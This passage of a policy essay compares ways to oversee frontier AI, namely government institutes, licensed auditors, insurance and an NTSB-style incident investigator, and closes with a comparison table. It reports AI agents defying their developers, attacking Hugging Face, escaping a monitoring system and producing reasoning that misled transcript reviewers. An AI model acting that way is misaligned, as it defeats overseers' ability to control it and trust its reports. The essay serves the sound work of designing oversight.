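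AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so the report reflected badly on its own precautions as well as on the models. This is good evidence that AISI publishes some inconvenient findings, though outsiders can't tell how much it keeps private. The case also shows that a public tester can be partly responsible for an incident, and someone else would then have to investigate.

A publicly funded institute can lose its mandate after an election, and it depends on politicians who may want AI companies to invest in their country or to stay ahead of China. In October 2023 the president ordered the American standards agency NIST, CAISI's parent body, to write guidance for testing AI models. A new administration rescinded the order in January 2025, though the work continued because the administration's later AI plan still supported evaluation. The body that inspects American accounting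 firms lost most of its board and part of its budget in a similar way.

Recruitment is difficult too, because a government has to compete with developers for many of the same people. *The Inspector* (thesythesis.ai) argues that independent oversight is impossible because auditing an advanced model takes the same skills as building one. That conclusion is too strong, since one researcher each from METR and Redwood found real weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks.

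Stein and colleagues propose that public bodies carry out the safety tests that need deep access to a model, because these involve the most sensitive information and the largest risks to the public. Private auditors, under public supervision, would check a company's management and security and run the tests that need only ordinary access. Stein and colleagues estimate, as a rough first approximation, that even with this division an institute in the United States or the EU might need hundreds of employees, as regulators in nuclear safety and medicine do.

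### Incident investigators

METR proposed in July 2026 that outsiders should lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the most serious cases in which AI agents defy their developers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models took part, which safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the cause, such as a training run that rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it.

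METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and tools to search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough investigations, researchers would retrain a model without part of the data to see whether the misbehaviour disappeared. This could take weeks or months, though investigators could publish the basic facts sooner if the inquiry were narrower.

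METR and Redwood had far less access when they examined the Hugging Face attack. They couldn't run the main model at all, according to a passage of their report that a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation*. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible way to contain a dangerous system, but it prevented the investigators from testing their explanations. METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the AI tools the investigators used to read the transcripts were "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning.

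Tom's Guide reports that METR is now also investigating Anthropic's incidents, but developers still decide whether to give outsiders access. In Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI call for a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes. The NTSB can demand evidence, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. Arnold and Llerena would give an AI investigator similar powers, limit each inquiry to the incident that triggered it, and protect some confidential information by law.

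An airline cannot choose its crash investigator, pay a more lenient one or restrict the inquiry to a single week. An equivalent system for investigating AI incidents would take these choices away from developers, but it would depend on someone noticing and reporting the incident. Plane crashes are obvious, whereas OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models had attacked Hugging Face.

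Reporting rules would not have ensured an inquiry either. California officials said the attack fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI recommends requiring companies to report near misses, including those during training and internal use, and having independent investigators examine the serious ones. It also proposes testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

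Near misses are useful because they are more common than accidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that aviation and healthcare collect extensive data on accidents and near misses, so investigators can study individual cases and look for patterns across many. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from leading developers acted against their users' intentions. In September, its president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers need "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems have done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

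Investigations of near misses could also expose careless auditors. If an auditor had approved Larkfield's monitoring system and agents then escaped it three times, an investigator could compare the audit report with what had happened. Under the earlier assumptions, Larkfield's auditor would profit more from honesty once its chance of exposure rose from 5% to just over 10%. The investigation records would also help officials decide whether to renew a private regulator's licence, and help insurers set premiums.

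The NTSB's weakness is that it can only make recommendations. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington and killed 67 people. After a year's investigation, the NTSB made 50 recommendations. One was to require equipment that shows pilots the aircraft around them, which it had been recommending since 2008, according to WTOP News' *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026). In February 2026 the equipment was still not required, and a bill to require it had just failed in the House. AVweb's *NTSB* reports that opponents objected to the cost and called the technology "emerging", although air traffic controllers had begun using it in 2001.

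The NTSB was at least free to object. It published a comparison of its recommendations with a weaker House bill and told Congress it could not support the bill. GovAI's proposal for AI would go a little further by requiring developers to plan repairs and having someone check that they carry them out.

### How the schemes compare

The table rates the government institutes as they work now and the other schemes as their supporters propose them. The common fund is the voluntary version, and the investigator is the one Arnold and Llerena want, with powers like the NTSB's.

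| Scheme | Appointment | Payment | Access | Publication | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | Good: the fund assigns the auditor | Fair: the auditor is safe, but a large contributor could leave the fund | Poor: the fund has no right to see records | Unclear: future standards would settle it | Fair: steady money, but few qualified people |
| Licensed private regulators | Poor: the developer chooses from a list and can switch | Poor: the developer pays | Good if hiring one is compulsory, since the regulator can demand data | Fair: officials check results, but the public may see little | Fair: fees could attract new firms, but there are few clients |
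| Compulsory insurance | Fair: the developer picks the insurer, which picks the assessor | Fair: the developer pays, but the insurer bears some of the cost of its mistakes | Good: an insurer can refuse cover if it sees too little | Poor: assessments are valuable to competitors | Poor for catastrophes, which are too large and rare to price well |
| Government institutes | Good: officials appoint the staff | Good: taxpayers fund them, though politicians can cut the budget | Poor: developers can refuse | Fair: AISI has published awkward findings but chooses what to release | Fair: deep testing may need hundreds of staff |
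| Incident investigator | Good: a serious incident triggers the inquiry | Good: taxpayers would fund it | Good: it could compel evidence | Good: its job would include telling the public what happened | Fair: it would need scarce experts and could act only after an incident |
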